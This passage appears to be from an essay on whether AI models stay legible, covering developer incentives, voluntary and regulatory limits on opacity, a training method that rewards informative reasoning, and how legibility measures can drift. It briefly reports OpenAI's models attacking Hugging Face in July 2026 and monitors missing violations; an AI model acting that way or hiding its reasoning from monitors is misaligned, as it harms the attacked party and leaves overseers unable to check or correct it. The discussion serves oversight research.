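The argument that a capability goal leads to opaque models fails if somebody else, such as a customer, pays for legibility. A hospital may refuse a model whose reasoning nobody can check, but most of the customers in Kahn's report want lower bills and would not see the full reasoning anyway.

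Developers have their own reasons to keep models legible. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that written reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI also calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the documents in which it argues that a model is safe enough to train or use. If a developer can't release a model without such a case, legibility has commercial value that capability benchmarks don't measure.

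That value may still be too small. In the example with b = 3, suppose the developer receives 1 of the 3 points and users, auditors and the public receive the other 2. The developer then picks D, which has the highest total for b = 1 (87), although A would be best for everyone together. Competition makes this worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, warned Pachocki that other companies might go further with hidden reasoning even if OpenAI did not, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard with thoughtful technical specifications.

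A standard that required a legibility of at least 4 would change the outcome directly, because D would be ineligible and the developer would choose C. For now, the closest thing to such a standard is voluntary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described readable reasoning as one of the industry's few red lines, which OpenAI would be violating if the reports about Astra were accurate. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, and it has promised to explain its approach later. A limit that a company sets for itself is useful, but the company can change it.

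Public authorities could set a firmer limit on opacity. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says that the ability to observe a model's behaviour is already critical under some regulatory regimes. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that capability must not come at the expense of scrutability, because unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. But a duty to observe behaviour is weaker than a duty to keep reasoning readable. Astra's actions are easier to monitor than Sol's and its reasoning is harder to monitor, so Astra might better satisfy a duty that covers only behaviour.

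Any such rule needs a measure of legibility and a way for developers to improve it. Bakker and Anwar offer a possible method, an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information,

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the reasoning.

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If a reader of the reasoning can predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits. The method needs no monitor, so it does not train the model to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning had been degraded beforehand. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

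This is encouraging evidence that legibility does not have to keep falling if developers reward it. The experiments do not show that a company competing to release a leading model would pay for the extra stage. A model's reasoning can also be informative about its answer without fully explaining what caused it.

### Do the other goals drift too?

Research can drift under any goal once people optimise a measure of it. Under a capability goal, models can become more opaque even if the measure is perfect, because a more opaque model may really be more capable. When the goal is legibility, scientific understanding or debuggability, drift usually means that the measure no longer tracks the goal.

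If legibility is the goal, a developer can improve the score with explanations that readers like. Those explanations may not help anyone understand the model. The monitor had more to read when it was shown the written reasoning, yet it missed more violations. A developer who rewarded only clarity might get a model whose explanations were easy to follow but whose computation was no easier to understand.

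Researchers who pursue scientific understanding face this problem too. Gao expects them to find flaws in their current measures of understanding and to need new ones, which he considers normal in a healthy field. That is reasonable as long as researchers keep looking for flaws, but they may not look hard when their careers can depend on their scores. Gao himself complains that researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter tests that make their results look less impressive.

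Somani thinks that pursuing debuggability makes models less likely to become opaque. It does give developers a reason to prefer mechanisms they can locate and change. But an engineer judged by how many faults she certifies as repaired can make her work easier by choosing smaller domains or defining each fault more narrowly. A certified repair also need not be readable, so a thousand of them could make the model more reliable on those domains while people understood it less than before.
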